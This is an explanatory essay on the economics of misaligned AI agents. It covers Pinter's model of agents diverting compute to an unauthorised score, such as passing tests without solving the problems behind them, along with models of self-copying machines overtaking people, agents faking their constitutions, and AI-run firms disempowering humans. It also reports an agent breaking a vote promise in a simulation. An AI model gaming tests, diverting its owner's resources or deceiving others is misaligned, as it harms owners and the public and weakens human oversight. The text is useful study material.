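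Diversion is when an agent spends its owner's resources on something she didn't want, and it usually costs the firm money. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) therefore models an agent that values both its firm's profit and an unauthorised score, and examines how far price competition would restrain it.

### Loyal agents that harm other people

The cases so far mainly harm the owner. But an agent can also do exactly what its owner wants and harm everyone else, as the firms that pumped the shared groundwater did. Skipping the $80 check was the right decision for the law firm, so an agent better aligned with the firm would not have helped the firm's clients.

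"Alignment" can mean owner alignment, where an agent does what its owner wants, or social alignment, where it also takes proper account of other people its actions affect. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield include those people, along with the designer and the user, among the humans whose values matter.

In economic theory, serving owners also avoids waste for society if competition is perfect and there is a market for everything, including harm to third parties. Trade then continues until nobody can gain without someone else losing. Real markets don't meet these conditions, and even markets that did would give little weight to people who own little. In the land auction, for example, a perfectly loyal agent with no gaps in its contract would still sell a field to a fund that outbid a hungry family, without gaming any measure.

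The textbook remedy for a disloyal manager, selling him the firm for a lump sum, doesn't remove this problem. He would keep all later profits, so he would have every reason to look after the firm's equipment. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest a similar approach for AI. A company could reward a system that labels photographs for its wider effects on the business, such as advertising revenue and bad publicity, as well as for correct labels. The system would then have a reason not to insult customers, because doing so would cost the company money, but it would have no such reason to protect people who buy nothing from the company and can't sue it.

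The owner of a disloyal agent will usually find the damage in her accounts eventually, and she has a strong reason to correct it. But if a loyal agent makes money by harming other people, its owner's accounts show only the profit. Any correction then has to come from the owner's conscience, the people harmed, or a government acting for them.

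## Do market prices keep such agents in check?

Market competition could remove wasteful agents, because waste raises a company's costs. Suppose two delivery companies each need 100 hours of useful compute a day to plan their routes. One company's agent uses a fifth of its compute for something else, so the company has to rent 125 hours to get 100. If compute makes up 40% of its rival's costs and their other costs are equal, the wasteful company's total costs are 10% higher. It has to charge more or earn less, which drives away customers and investors, so its owner looks for a better agent. On this view, a wasteful agent would be replaced before it could take over an economy.

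Competition restrains a single wasteful agent, because the company using it has higher costs and loses customers to its rivals. If every company rents a similar agent, they all have the same extra costs and none loses customers. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, a November 2026 paper by Gabor Pinter of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, examines this case. The paper gives his own views, not the Bank's. The firms in its basic model are identical, so none can undercut another by having a better agent, and prices can restrain the agents only by changing which actions are worthwhile for them.

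### An agent with two aims

Pinter's agent controls a firm's computing capacity, A. It diverts an amount b to a task that the owner didn't authorise, such as passing tests without solving the problem behind them, and uses the rest for the firm's work. It chooses b to make this sum as large as possible:

m(X)Π(A − b) + f(b)

Π is the firm's profit, which depends on the useful capacity, A − b. f(b) is the agent's score on the unauthorised task, a proxy worth nothing to the owner. f rises with b, but each extra unit of b adds less than the one before. X is the total amount that all firms' agents divert, and m(X) is the fraction of income that people can expect to keep, given the risk that diversion causes a disaster. For example, if there is a 40% chance of a disaster that destroys half of all income, m is 0.8. The owner knows what the agent values but can't enforce how it uses the capacity.

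The agent diverts capacity until one more unit would cost it as much in expected profit as it would add to the score. As an illustration, let total capacity be 1, useful capacity a, profit √a, and the score 0.2 × log(1 + b/0.1). The agent's condition is then:

0.5m/√a = 0.2/(1.1 − a)

The left side is the expected profit from a little more useful capacity, and the right side is what the same capacity would add to the score. The agent diverts about 25% of capacity if no disaster is possible (m = 1) and about 31% if m is 0.8. These numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates for real agents.

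An agent with the wrong aims may never act on them. If this agent valued the score a quarter as much, even the first bit of diversion would cost it as much profit as it gained in score, so with m at 1 it would divert nothing. But prices don't restrain an agent that doesn't value profit at all. They restrain other agents only if those agents respond to small changes in profit, as textbook traders do. Hadfield and Koh note that language models can behave this way in choices about risk and time, but warn against assuming that the standard predictions therefore apply.

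### How falling wages restrain agents

In Pinter's model, firms need workers as well as compute. When agents everywhere divert more compute, workers have less useful compute to work with, so firms want fewer of them at the old wage. The number of workers is fixed, so the wage falls until everyone has a job. Lower wages raise the profit from each remaining unit of useful compute, so agents that value profit divert less than they otherwise would. Pinter calls this effect price discipline, though total output and profits still fall.

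The illustration above kept the wage fixed. Suppose instead that the wage adjusts, that doubling the workforce alone would raise output by 41%, and that doubling useful compute alone would raise it by 19%. With m at 1, the wage ends up about 6% lower than if no agent diverted anything, and diversion settles at 23% instead of 25%. With m at 0.8, diversion settles at 29% instead of 31%. In this example, the market restrains the agents only slightly, and it does so by lowering the pay of workers who did not cause the waste.

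Automation can reduce diversion even though it weakens the restraint that wages place on agents. In one of Pinter's examples, automation lowers labour's share of income from 65% to 55%. Output rises by 5% and wages fall by 11%, yet diversion falls from 11.4% of capacity to 6.6%, because useful work earns more and agents give up more profit when they divert. The example keeps the amount of compute fixed. If automation led firms to install more, the extra capacity could cancel this improvement.

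### When everyone shares the loss

Diversion can also harm other firms. Pinter's example is the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. He assumes that as agents divert more capacity in total, a common loss (an event that destroys part of the whole economy's income) becomes more likely. Such a loss cuts profits but doesn't lower an agent's score, because an agent keeps its credit for tests it has passed. A higher risk of loss therefore makes useful work less attractive compared with the score, so agents divert more capacity and raise the risk further.

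This feedback can give the same economy two different outcomes. In another of Pinter's examples, agents that expect little diversion divert about 3% of capacity, while agents that expect a great deal divert about 87%, so either expectation proves correct. At 3%, his equations give a 14% chance of a common loss, and people can expect to keep about 86% of what the economy could produce. At 87%, the loss is almost certain, and they can expect to keep about 1.5%. A third solution, at 35%, is unstable because small errors in agents' expectations would grow.

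In this example, the better outcome would disappear abruptly if the agents valued the score just over 18% more, leaving only the high-diversion outcome. High diversion would be ruled out only if they valued the score about 27% less than they did originally.

However, the common loss in this example destroys 99% of income. If it destroyed half and nothing else changed, Pinter's equations would have only one solution, with about 2% diversion. So whether an economy could get stuck at high diversion depends heavily on how much damage agents can do at once.

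### Too much AI in one sector, too little in another

Pinter next lets owners decide how much computing capacity to install. Each owner allows for her own agent's diversion but takes wages and the risk of a common loss as given. When all owners expand together, they bid up wages, so useful work becomes less profitable and agents divert more. The extra diversion also makes a common loss more likely, which hurts people directly and leads agents to divert still more. In an economy with one sector, owners therefore install too much capacity, as long as the feedback between risk and diversion isn't strong enough to sustain itself. In Pinter's numerical example, the last unit of capacity does people 0.200 units of harm and only 0.141 units of good, measured in welfare, and the best level of capacity is 14% below what owners install.

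With two sectors, owners can install too little compute. Suppose one sector makes consumer devices, the other makes software, and customers need both. If device makers install more compute, they produce more devices, and software becomes relatively scarce. Its price rises, useful work on software earns more, and the software companies' agents divert less. Device makers don't receive this benefit, so they have no reason to count it when they invest.

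In Pinter's example, agents divert about 61% of capacity in one sector and 0.25% in the other. Adding a unit of capacity to the high-diversion sector raises total diversion by 0.63 units, while adding one to the low-diversion sector lowers it by 0.02. Pinter then tried 27 combinations of how strongly the two sectors' agents value their scores. Slightly expanding the low-diversion sector made people better off in 25 of them, but reduced total diversion in only 14. In the remaining 11 of those 25, the gain in production outweighed the extra risk. The reduction in diversion disappears when customers can easily replace one product with the other, because a shortage of software then raises its price too little.

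### Charges on compute and checks on agents

A government could correct overinvestment by charging firms for each unit of capacity and returning the money to households. The tax on automated jobs discussed earlier would discourage layoffs instead. In the two-sector example, a small charge makes people better off if it falls on the high-diversion sector, but worse off if it falls on the other. Charging both sectors the same small amount helps in all 27 combinations, but only slightly. A charge of about a tenth of the cost of installing another unit is worth as much to people as a 0.047% rise in consumption, or about $24 a year for a household that spends $50,000. Targeting the high-diversion sector would do more, but a government would first have to find out where agents divert most.

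Owners can also pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for an agent to earn credit for code that only appears to work. More verification reduces diversion. But when every firm verifies more, useful production grows, wages rise and useful work becomes less profitable, which cancels part of the improvement. Extra verification therefore doesn't always leave people better off. Pinter finds a clearer gain when firms shift a little spending from compute to verification. Useful output stays about the same, agents divert less, and a common loss becomes less likely.

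These results assume that each agent is too small to affect wages or the common risk. A single provider that ran the agents of many firms would take both into account. Diversion would be more attractive to the provider because it would lower its clients' wage bills, but it would also endanger all their income. Pinter finds that either effect can be stronger, so concentrating control could increase or reduce diversion.

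### Where the reassuring estimate comes from

Pinter had no measurements of how much real agents divert, so he asked AI models. Grok 4.7, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each assessed an imagined population of 10,000 software firms three times. His equations have a single solution for the central answers from each assessment. In these solutions, agents divert between 1.0% and 6.6% of capacity, and the chance of a common loss in a year is between 0.1% and 1.3%.

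This is weak evidence that diversion is low, because the low estimates came from the AI models' own answers. Those answers put diversion at 1% to 6.5% before Pinter added any common risk, which then raised it by at most 0.13 percentage points. Pinter acknowledges that low diversion was largely an input. He also couldn't verify which versions of the models had answered. The models may share blind spots, so twelve similar answers are much weaker evidence than twelve independent measurements.

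The same AI models supplied 36 scenarios, and in two of them the chance of a common loss was about 68% and 83%. Pinter also reproduced the trap of two stable outcomes using values listed as possible in one response, although no model had proposed that combination. The exercise shows what would follow if the models' guesses were right. Checking those guesses would require records of how real agents use their compute.

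### Can buyers weed out bad agents?

Pinter's agents never change their aims. In practice, companies replace agents and copy the ones they like, so competition can change which aims are common. Pinter suggests that companies could restrain agents by switching to providers whose models divert less.

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) gives a reason to think having many providers helps. If every developer tries to build a faithful model and misses by an independent random error, the average of many models will be close to what people want. With 25 models, the typical error of the average is a fifth of a single model's. But if all the developers make the same mistake, for example by rewarding their models for passing the same flawed test, averaging does not reduce it.

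Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, explain why buyers may fail to weed out bad agents even with excellent information. Their model is the one mentioned at the start, which ends with no human consumption. In the January 2024 version, since revised, each machine uses electricity to copy itself and then uses the rest to make goods for people. A sound machine makes one copy, to replace itself when it wears out. A copying error occasionally produces a mutant that makes slightly more copies and fewer goods.

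If buyers can read a machine's software perfectly, mutants sell for less, so firms give them less electricity and they die out. If buyers can't tell the machines apart, mutants get as much electricity as the others and take over. Ely and Szentes prove that mutants also take over eventually if inspection is at all imperfect, because a small enough mutation gains more from extra copies than it loses from the risk of detection.

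For example, suppose buyers measure how many copies a machine makes, with an error of up to 0.1 either way, and large errors are rarer than small ones. A mutant that makes 1.05 copies might give a reading higher than any sound machine could give 12.5% of the time. If buyers scrap all its copies whenever that happens, it leaves 0.92 copies per generation on average and dies out. A mutant that makes 1.01 copies gives such a reading only 0.5% of the time, so it leaves 1.005 copies on average and spreads.

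The theorem describes where the economy ends up but not how long it takes to get there. In this example, the fastest-spreading mutants double in number about every 140 generations. If inspection were ten times as precise, doubling would take about 14,000 generations. Better inspection could protect people for a very long time, but it would never make the economy permanently safe. Ely and Szentes also assume that people can unplug machines but can't change their software. A company that reinstalled a checked original would erase the accumulated errors.

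### Agents that police one another

*Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) assumes that people have lost control and asks whether agents could keep one another faithful. In the model, agents run farms that grow either hops or barley, and they must trade to make beer. Each agent gives some of its beer to people and uses the rest to acquire more farms, so generous agents expand more slowly. Each agent also follows a constitution, a short written list of principles that other agents can read before deciding whether to trade with it.

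Chassang simulated this economy with an OpenAI language model making the decisions for 100 farms over 100 rounds. In each round 40 farms changed hands, and agents could revise their constitutions. He ran the simulation ten times with each of three starting constitutions.

| Starting rule | Share of beer given to people | Beer given to people | Total beer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give people at least half | 13.9% | 2,371 | 17,016 |
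| Also refuse partners that don't promise people at least 40% | 21.6% | 3,412 | 15,787 |
| Also refuse partners that aren't as selective themselves | 26.7% | 3,472 | 13,034 |

The strictest rule left people the largest share, but agents refused so many trades that people received hardly any more beer than under the middle rule. Agents became less generous over time in all three cases, and over the last 20 rounds people received only about 6% of the beer.

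A lone selfish agent in a strict population finds nobody to trade with and dies out. But if new selfish agents keep appearing, there may eventually be enough of them to trade with each other. If strict agents give away half their beer, they outgrow selfish ones only while they make up more than two thirds of the population, so they can lose their majority much more easily than win it back. In Chassang's simplified mathematical version, a population of ten would consist almost entirely of selfish agents more than 99% of the time.

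Chassang's remedy is a "pragmatic" agent. While agents like it form a large majority, it gives to people and refuses to trade with selfish agents. Otherwise it trades with everyone and keeps its beer. This rule survives continual mutation in the mathematical model, and in the simulation it kept people's share higher for longer than the other rules did. But people get nothing whenever their defenders are in the minority. The rule also requires agents to recognise each other's real principles, and a selfish agent would profit from displaying a false constitution. The simulation's 100 rounds don't correspond to any number of years, because Chassang made farms and constitutions change unusually fast to save money.

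### Who does the selecting?

Selection may be much safer while people choose which agents to copy. Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition would favour selfish systems. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich reply that even ruthless competition need not do so, because buyers may prefer docile systems. They agree with him that AI systems reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make a similar distinction in a 2026 paper whose abstract appears in The Living Library. People control reproduction in their "breeder" scenarios. In their "ecosystem" scenarios that control erodes, and selfish copying reliably produces cheating and deception, even in very simple systems.

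Ely and Szentes, and separately Chassang, describe economies in which people no longer choose the software. In Pinter's model the agents' aims stay fixed, so his results apply to a period too short for selection to change those aims much. Over a longer period, the aims could shift in either direction. If the delivery companies copied the agents with the best test scores, they would end up with agents that put more weight on scores. In Pinter's example with two stable outcomes, raising that weight by little more than 18% removes the better outcome. If the companies instead copied the agents that earned the most profit over several years, they would probably get less diversion.

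But selection for profit has the same weakness as Chassang's farms. Companies copy an agent less often if it gives up profit to benefit people who are neither owners nor customers.

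## Who would own the machines and their profits?

If competition favours agents that serve only their owners, it matters a great deal who those owners are. Suppose an economy of 100 people used to produce 100 units of goods a year, or one per person, and produces 1,000 after automation. Of these, 980 go to the owners of the machines and 20 are paid as wages, which gives each person 0.2 units. The rest of each person's income depends on what they own.

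| Who owns the machines | Income of each of 90 people | Income of each of the other 10 | Income of AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, in equal parts | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| The 10 own 95%, the 90 share the rest | 0.74 | 93.3 | 0 |
| AI systems own 95%, all 100 people share the rest | 0.69 | 0.69 | 931 |

Most people do about as badly when a few rich people own the machines as when machines are the owners. In both cases they are poorer than before automation, although the economy produces ten times as much. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) similarly finds that profits going to foreigners have the same effect on the division of income inside a country as profits going to autonomous AI systems. A country with no AI companies of its own could therefore resemble the last row of the table even if every machine had a human owner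 somewhere.

The second row doesn't require misaligned AI, since every agent in it could be doing what its owner wants. The third row could also begin with obedient agents, for example if owners hand over their companies to software that runs them better. But people lose out in that case only if the AI systems spend the income on something other than people. A machine-owned fund that paid out its 931 units equally would leave everyone with 10, as in the first row.

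Equal ownership may not last, either. Someone who sells her machines to pay a debt is left with 0.2 units a year, and people who save more gradually buy out those who save less.

### How widely people own capital today

Work is spread fairly evenly because everyone has just one brain, whereas capital can accumulate without limit and pass to heirs. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one person has everything. In American figures that Growiec and colleagues take from Trammell and Patel, it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for publicly traded shares. Ownership of technology start-ups is even more concentrated. If wages shrank to a small part of all income, income inequality would rise towards that of capital, even if nobody's share of the capital changed.

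### What makes a few firms large

Training an advanced model is a fixed cost, meaning it stays the same however many customers use the model. If training costs $5 billion, a company with 100 million customers has to recover $50 from each, while a company with 5 million has to recover $1,000. A company can copy a finished model onto any suitable computer almost at once, so the leading company can serve a whole market as soon as it has the hardware.

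The data that agents produce as they work can increase the lead. Hadfield and Koh add that the usual limits on a firm's size may weaken. A very large firm is hard to run because human managers can pass on only part of what they know and employees need supervision. Agents can exchange information almost instantly and may need less supervision. In one model that Hadfield and Koh describe, falling coordination costs cause a sudden change from many specialised firms to a few that operate in many industries.

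A newcomer also needs compute. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. That is 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Few companies could persuade suppliers to accept such a large commitment.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, have the opposite effect because a small firm that uses one avoids the cost of training. However, Hadfield and Koh warned in 2025 that the smaller open models lacked the abilities of the largest private ones. Competition can also destroy the profits that large fixed costs seem to protect. If two companies have each spent $5 billion on similar models, either can win customers by cutting its price, and both may end up charging little more than the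 cost of running the computers. Customers would then receive most of the benefit, even with only two sellers in the market.

### Who is making the profits?

So far Nvidia, which makes chips, has earned far more than Anthropic, which makes AI models. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports that Nvidia made a net profit of $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. That is a profit margin of about 56%. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter on revenue of $17 billion, which was 47% more than in the second quarter.

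Nvidia's customers are also large. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) puts sales to "hyperscale" customers, the companies with the biggest data centres, at $60.1 billion out of $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue. That is 56%, down from the 69% a year earlier implied by the growth rates in the same report. Smaller cloud companies and ordinary businesses are buying a growing share of the chips. Who buys the hardware is only a rough guide to who will control the services that run on it.

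Growiec and colleagues have a theory of why the owners of hardware might receive most of the profits. In their model, production needs physical capital, K (including chips and robots), and thinking, S, which people or AI can supply. Neither is much use without the other. In a simple version, physical capital's share of income is S/(K + S), so its owners receive half of all income when K and S are equal, and 90% when S is nine times K. Once AI can do every essential task, software can spread to all the available hardware. Hardware then becomes scarce and its share of income rises towards 100%, while the shares of human work and AI software fall towards zero.

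That limit may be too extreme. Growiec and colleagues also assume that physical capital and thinking grow at the same rate in the long run, and in that case the share of physical capital could stop rising well short of 100%. Their framework also leaves out monopoly. A company with the only software good enough for a job could charge heavily for it, even if copies cost little to make. Nvidia's margin may be due as much to weak competition as to a general shortage of hardware. Anthropic's loss may be due to the cost of growing quickly, and Growiec and colleagues suspect that AI companies now keep prices low to attract customers.

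At least some of these profits reach people. Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to its shareholders in the quarter, or 43% of its net profit. But shareholders can use their dividends to buy more shares in companies that build machines.

### Can households buy protection?

Someone worried about losing her job to AI could buy shares in AI companies, which might rise if AI replaced her, but she would need a large holding to make up for her lost salary. Suppose she earns $50,000 a year and has $20,000 in AI shares. If the shares rise tenfold and she can spend 4% of their value each year, they give her $8,000 a year. To replace her whole salary, she would have needed $125,000 in shares before the rise.

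People who want a share of AI profits may also find too few investments for sale. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) examines a household that fears a "negative singularity", a sudden leap in AI productivity that takes away much of its income. The household can buy shares in listed AI companies, but much of the gain may go to founders, early investors and companies that don't exist yet, whose stakes it can't buy. Economists call markets incomplete when people can't buy protection against a risk they face.

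In the paper's main example, the leap raises total consumption by 50% but halves the household's share of it, so the household consumes 25% less than before. The dividends of listed AI companies also more than triple. Because AI shares pay out most when the household has less to consume, the household will pay a lot for them. If the chance of such a leap is 1% a year, with no risk of human extinction, households pay $26.50 for each dollar of annual dividends from AI companies and $13.30 for each dollar from other companies. With a chance of 0.1%, the prices are $10.40 and $9.80. Fear of AI thus makes shares that protect against it expensive, and when all households try to buy more of them at once, they mostly raise the price.

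Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote the paper's preface, and a team of AI agents wrote the rest from his outline. Chen warns in the preface that one result, on when households would block AI development, is incorrect as written. The model explains why people might overpay for AI shares, but it can't show how much protection the shares would give, because it assumes the size of the household's loss instead of calculating it from the number of shares the household holds.

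Anthropic's flotation on 19 November 2026 shows that households can become owners but may get very little. At the offer price of $83 a share, the company was worth about $1.1 trillion, and earlier investors already owned most of it. The shares on offer were worth $81.3 billion, about 7% of the company. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, reports that up to 20% of them were for retail investors. That is at most 1.5% of the company, or about $125 for each American household if divided equally. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic makes stock market debut*, expects index funds and workplace pension plans to buy the stock over time, so households may acquire more without choosing to.

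These shareholders own part of the profits but can't direct the company. Anthropic's seven co-founders together control 50.1% of the votes, and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors. The Tech Portal notes that public shareholders can't outvote the founders or the trust. This arrangement may protect the company's public mission from investors who care only about profit, but it also means that more people could own shares without gaining control over the company.

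### Sharing income or sharing ownership

A government could provide the insurance that markets don't. Chen considers an extreme case in which total consumption rises tenfold while the household's share falls from 70% to 3.5%. Without help, the household would consume half as much as before. A 30% tax on the AI owners' consumption, paid to the household, would raise the household's consumption to 3.5 times its original level, even if 27% of the revenue were lost to waste and administration. If the economy grows this much, even a very inefficient transfer can leave the household better off, provided that a government can still collect the tax.

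Machine income could be shared in two ways in the table's second economy. Under a 20% tax on machine income, paid out equally, each person would receive 1.96 units, and the poorer 90 would each have an income of about 2.6, up from 0.74. The state could instead give everyone an equal stake in 20% of the machines, which Growiec and colleagues call universal basic capital. The poorer 90 would again have about 2.6 units each, but the added income would come from machines they owned rather than from a tax-funded payment.

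Growiec and colleagues prefer shared ownership because it grows automatically with the stock of machines, whereas a fixed payment rises only if the law changes. They also speculate that if the ten rich owners keep all the machines, they will have a reason to hide income, move capital abroad and lobby for smaller payments. Under the shared ownership proposal, nobody may sell or accumulate the basic stakes, because otherwise the old inequality would return. Some people would resent this restriction.

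The other policies they compare do less well, or depend more on circumstances:

- Permits to build robots or chips, sold at auction, work much like a tax on capital. Evasion is harder because a company has to pay before it builds.
- Taxes on land and energy are difficult to escape, but natural resources now account for less than 5% of income.
- A consumption tax helps while people do most of the consuming. It raises little from AI systems that put everything into more machines.
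- A "token tax" on the use of AI models helps at first. If software's share of income then falls towards zero, so does the revenue.

The token tax ranks low because of a prediction that software will become abundant and cheap. If a few firms kept the price of software high, taxing it could be worthwhile for much longer.

### What the law lets machines own

AI systems currently have no legal personality, so they can't hold property in their own names. But a company can hold property, and software can run a company. One obstacle is that Delaware requires a corporation's directors to be human, as Arbel, Goldstein and Salib note in *How to Count AIs* (2026). A limited liability company (LLC) is more flexible because its members can arrange its management by private agreement. The law professors Shawn Bayern and Lynn LoPucki have argued that software could control an LLC.

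A person could try to create a company without human members by forming an LLC, putting money into it, signing an agreement that the company will follow a program's decisions, and then resigning as its only member. The company would keep its money but have no owner. It is doubtful that this would work, because many American states dissolve an LLC that goes 90 days without a member, and lawyers disagree about whether an agreement can prevent that. Wyoming and Tennessee also recognise DAOs, the software-run organisations from one of Critch's stories, as legal entities. Their laws allow a "consensus algorithm" to replace ordinary managers, but people can still own the organisation.

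Machines could control capital long before any law lets them own it. An owner who approves whatever her software recommends still legally owns the capital and receives the dividends. She loses the dividends only if the software can withhold them, and today she could ask a court to enforce her rights.

Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal form, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, which people would own and AI would run. It would work as follows:

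1. An identifiable person registers the A-corp, and a public record names its owners.
2. The owner gives a digital key to an AI manager. Only actions carrying the A-corp's digital certificate count legally as its own.
3. The manager can issue limited permissions to other agents, for example to spend up to $100.
4. The A-corp can own property, sign contracts, sue and be sued. Its owners normally risk only what they have put in.

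If a swarm of agents causes damage and half of them no longer exist, a court may be unable to tell which AI did it. With A-corps, the court could trace the damage to a company with assets and to a human owner. Arbel and colleagues expect the AI managers to guard those assets, because agents need money and compute to pursue their goals, and a manager that let careless agents use the key might lose both. A-corps that chose their agents badly would run out of resources and disappear, and the rest would respond to fines and lawsuits.

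Arbel and colleagues consider the objection that letting AI systems run companies (A-corps) could speed up the disempowerment of people. They answer that someone will receive the gains from automation in any case, and that without A-corps it may well be a few AI companies. A government can tax an A-corp's visible assets and share out the proceeds. Voters could also bar AI from critical industries, or let an A-corp grow only after it has a record of good conduct.

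The proposal answers the charge of secrecy well, but it deals less well with the accumulation of resources. It relies on agents that want to keep resources for their own goals, and on the survival of the A-corps that guard their resources best. The same traits would let machine-run firms outgrow people. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that an owner whose AI has different goals could take all the assets as dividends and close the company, or could pay the AI a kind of salary by letting it use some assets for itself. The second option would create capital that serves machines, with the owner's consent.

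Hadfield and Koh think a market of agents would need other institutions besides registration. The law seldom holds people responsible for acts they couldn't foresee or prevent, yet owners are giving agents increasingly general orders, so legislators may have to write new liability rules. Traders would need records of agents' past behaviour that the agents couldn't erase or falsify, though a permanent record could exclude an agent forever over one accident. Agents might need licences to work in law or finance, as people do. Inspectors might need to see training data and methods that companies now keep secret. Strict requirements could favour large firms, which can more easily pay for lawyers and tests.

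### Two economies side by side

Growiec and colleagues describe what could happen if AI systems came to control the income from their own work. Companies might grant them this control under competitive pressure, or the AI systems might take it. As long as the AI systems respected people's property, there would be two economies, one with machines owned by people and one with machines owned by AI systems. Both would invest, but the AI-owned economy would grow faster, so people's share of capital would shrink towards zero, as in the example of the machine-run funds.

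Inequality among people might even decline, as in the third row of the table, where every person has the same 0.69 units. But the two economies would share one planet. Growiec and colleagues say conflict over energy, land and minerals is possible, and that sufficiently capable AI might then ignore human property rights altogether. They don't model that conflict, and their comparison of policies assumes people avoid it.

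### Would the rights hold?

In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Beren Millidge argues against relying on a future that some people expect, in which humans do little work and live comfortably on income from the machines they own. He accepts that this is possible, and that it may be close to the best outcome from a purely human point of view. But property rights have value only while somebody records them, courts uphold them and managers pay what they owe. If AI systems did all these jobs, human owners would depend on the goodwill of the same systems that owed them money. They might also be unable to tell whether their companies were cheating them, for the same reasons that agents' work is hard to check.

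Owners can also lose economic importance without losing their property. In 1800 Britain's great landowners held much of the country's wealth. Over the next century new fortunes came from industry and finance, and from the 1870s cheap imported grain cut farm rents. The landowners still owned their land, but it made up a shrinking part of the economy. The same could happen to people who own today's companies if new, machine-run companies replace those businesses.

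The reply to Millidge is that property rights have often survived long after their holders stopped being useful. Retired people live on savings, infants inherit houses, and the Grosvenor family still owns land in London's Mayfair that it acquired through a marriage in 1677. Courts don't ask whether an owner contributes anything. Owners usually have a reason to defend each other's property, because a government that seizes one person's land may seize theirs next. AI-run companies might share that interest. Arbel and colleagues expect companies that profit from trade to help defend the legal order against an AI that breaks it.

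There are exceptions. Henry VIII's government closed England's monasteries between 1536 and 1540 and took their land. Most other landowners felt no need to resist, since many could buy the land. AI systems could likewise agree to take people's property while protecting one another's, if they could tell which was which. The retired and the very young also have relatives who vote, serve as judges and expect to be old one day. Machines would have no such ties to people unless people built them in. The historical record therefore supports the reply best while people still run the courts and the police.

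In that period, the larger problem for most people is that they own little. A family with $2,000 in savings can have a secure right to that money and still be unable to pay the rent.

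## What do AI agents do today when they run businesses and trade?

Researchers have put AI agents into simulated markets, and a few companies have let them run real shops. The results bear on the five claims behind the crowding-out scenario: agents come to run firms, competition spreads their use, the profits are reinvested in machines, the agents' or owners' aims diverge from most people's interests, and nobody can reverse the process. None of these experiments shows agents building up capital at people's expense.

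### Bidding for gigs

*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) simulates a freelance platform where, in each round, an agent either bids for jobs or trains to improve a skill. Clients can't see how skilled an agent is, so the platform ranks bids by price and by reputation, which depends on past work. An agent with a weaker record can therefore still win work by bidding less. In the main version, an agent's score is its reputation to the power 0.6, divided by its price (as a fraction of the client's budget) to the power 0.4, with some random variation. On a job with a $100 budget, an agent with a reputation of 0.8 that bids $90 ranks about level with one that has a reputation of 0.6 and bids $58.

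Eight language models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, competed against two simple fixed strategies for 100 rounds. Seven of the eight earned more than either fixed strategy. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B won the largest market share, 15%, and its winning bids averaged only 55% of the client's budget.

Pay fell when the platform published the previous round's winning prices, which showed agents what they had to undercut. Late in the simulation, the average winning bid was 61% of the budget instead of 71%, or $10 less on a job with a $100 budget. Agents also tended to train less, because a better reputation was worth less when they competed on price. Linking pay to quality roughly doubled the benefit to clients compared with a flat fee.

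A human freelancer can handle only a few projects at a time, while an AI agent can run many copies of itself. When Chiu and colleagues let each agent take more jobs per round, the agents with the best reputations took a disproportionate share. The effect was strongest when all jobs needed the same skill, with a Gini coefficient (a measure of inequality) of 0.70. With 64 different skills, agents could specialise, and the coefficient fell to 0.24. The 100 agents in these tests acted at random, so the figures reflect the platform's rules rather than any strategy.

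The experiment gives some support to the claim that competition spreads agents, because low bids won work and a few agents could take much of a market. But no people competed in it, and the agents paid nothing for computing power, so the fall in pay doesn't predict human wages. The agents also couldn't buy more machines with their earnings, so the experiment doesn't test the claim about reinvestment.

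### Six agents with a limited supply of energy

Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, tested whether agents would start to trade without being told to. They ran 24 small worlds, half with GPT models and half with DeepSeek models. Each world had six agents and ran for up to 25 days. An agent began with 38 units of energy. It used 3 units a day, plus 0.08 each time it called its language model, and dropped out permanently when it ran out. Agents could create new energy only by solving cybersecurity puzzles. Each world offered three a day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units. Agents could also send messages, give energy away and elect a leader.

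In the 12 worlds of the main experiment, agents transferred energy 86 times, including 18 loans that the borrower repaid within a day. Thirty of the transfers went to agents that could not otherwise have met their next daily charge. Some candidates for leader offered puzzles in return for votes. One of them won but broke its promise to a voter by giving all three puzzles to other agents, and later admitted this to the voter.

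In half of these worlds, the leader decided who got the puzzles, while in the others the leader had no power and the system handed out the puzzles at random. Leaders with power gave themselves more of the work, and inequality in work and energy was 0.085 higher in their worlds, on a scale from 0 to 1. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in forty. Their worlds also had fewer days when nobody received a puzzle.

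The set-up encouraged much of this behaviour. Agents worked out how to trade and bargain without a script, but Zhang and Shang gave them reasons to do so by supplying elections, a shortage of puzzles and a tool for transferring energy, and by instructing them to survive. In further tests, removing the instruction to survive made little difference. But when running out of energy had no consequences, the number of transfers in four worlds fell from 41 to 1, although agents still competed for puzzles. In a single world without puzzles, agents talked and voted but transferred nothing.

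These economies also shrank. The 72 agents in the main experiment started with a total of 2,736 units of energy, earned only 944 more, and lasted an average of about 11 of the 25 days. They couldn't use energy to buy additional agents or better machines. The experiment supports the idea that agents can trade with one another without human customers, as in the production web, but it doesn't support the claim that they would reinvest and grow.

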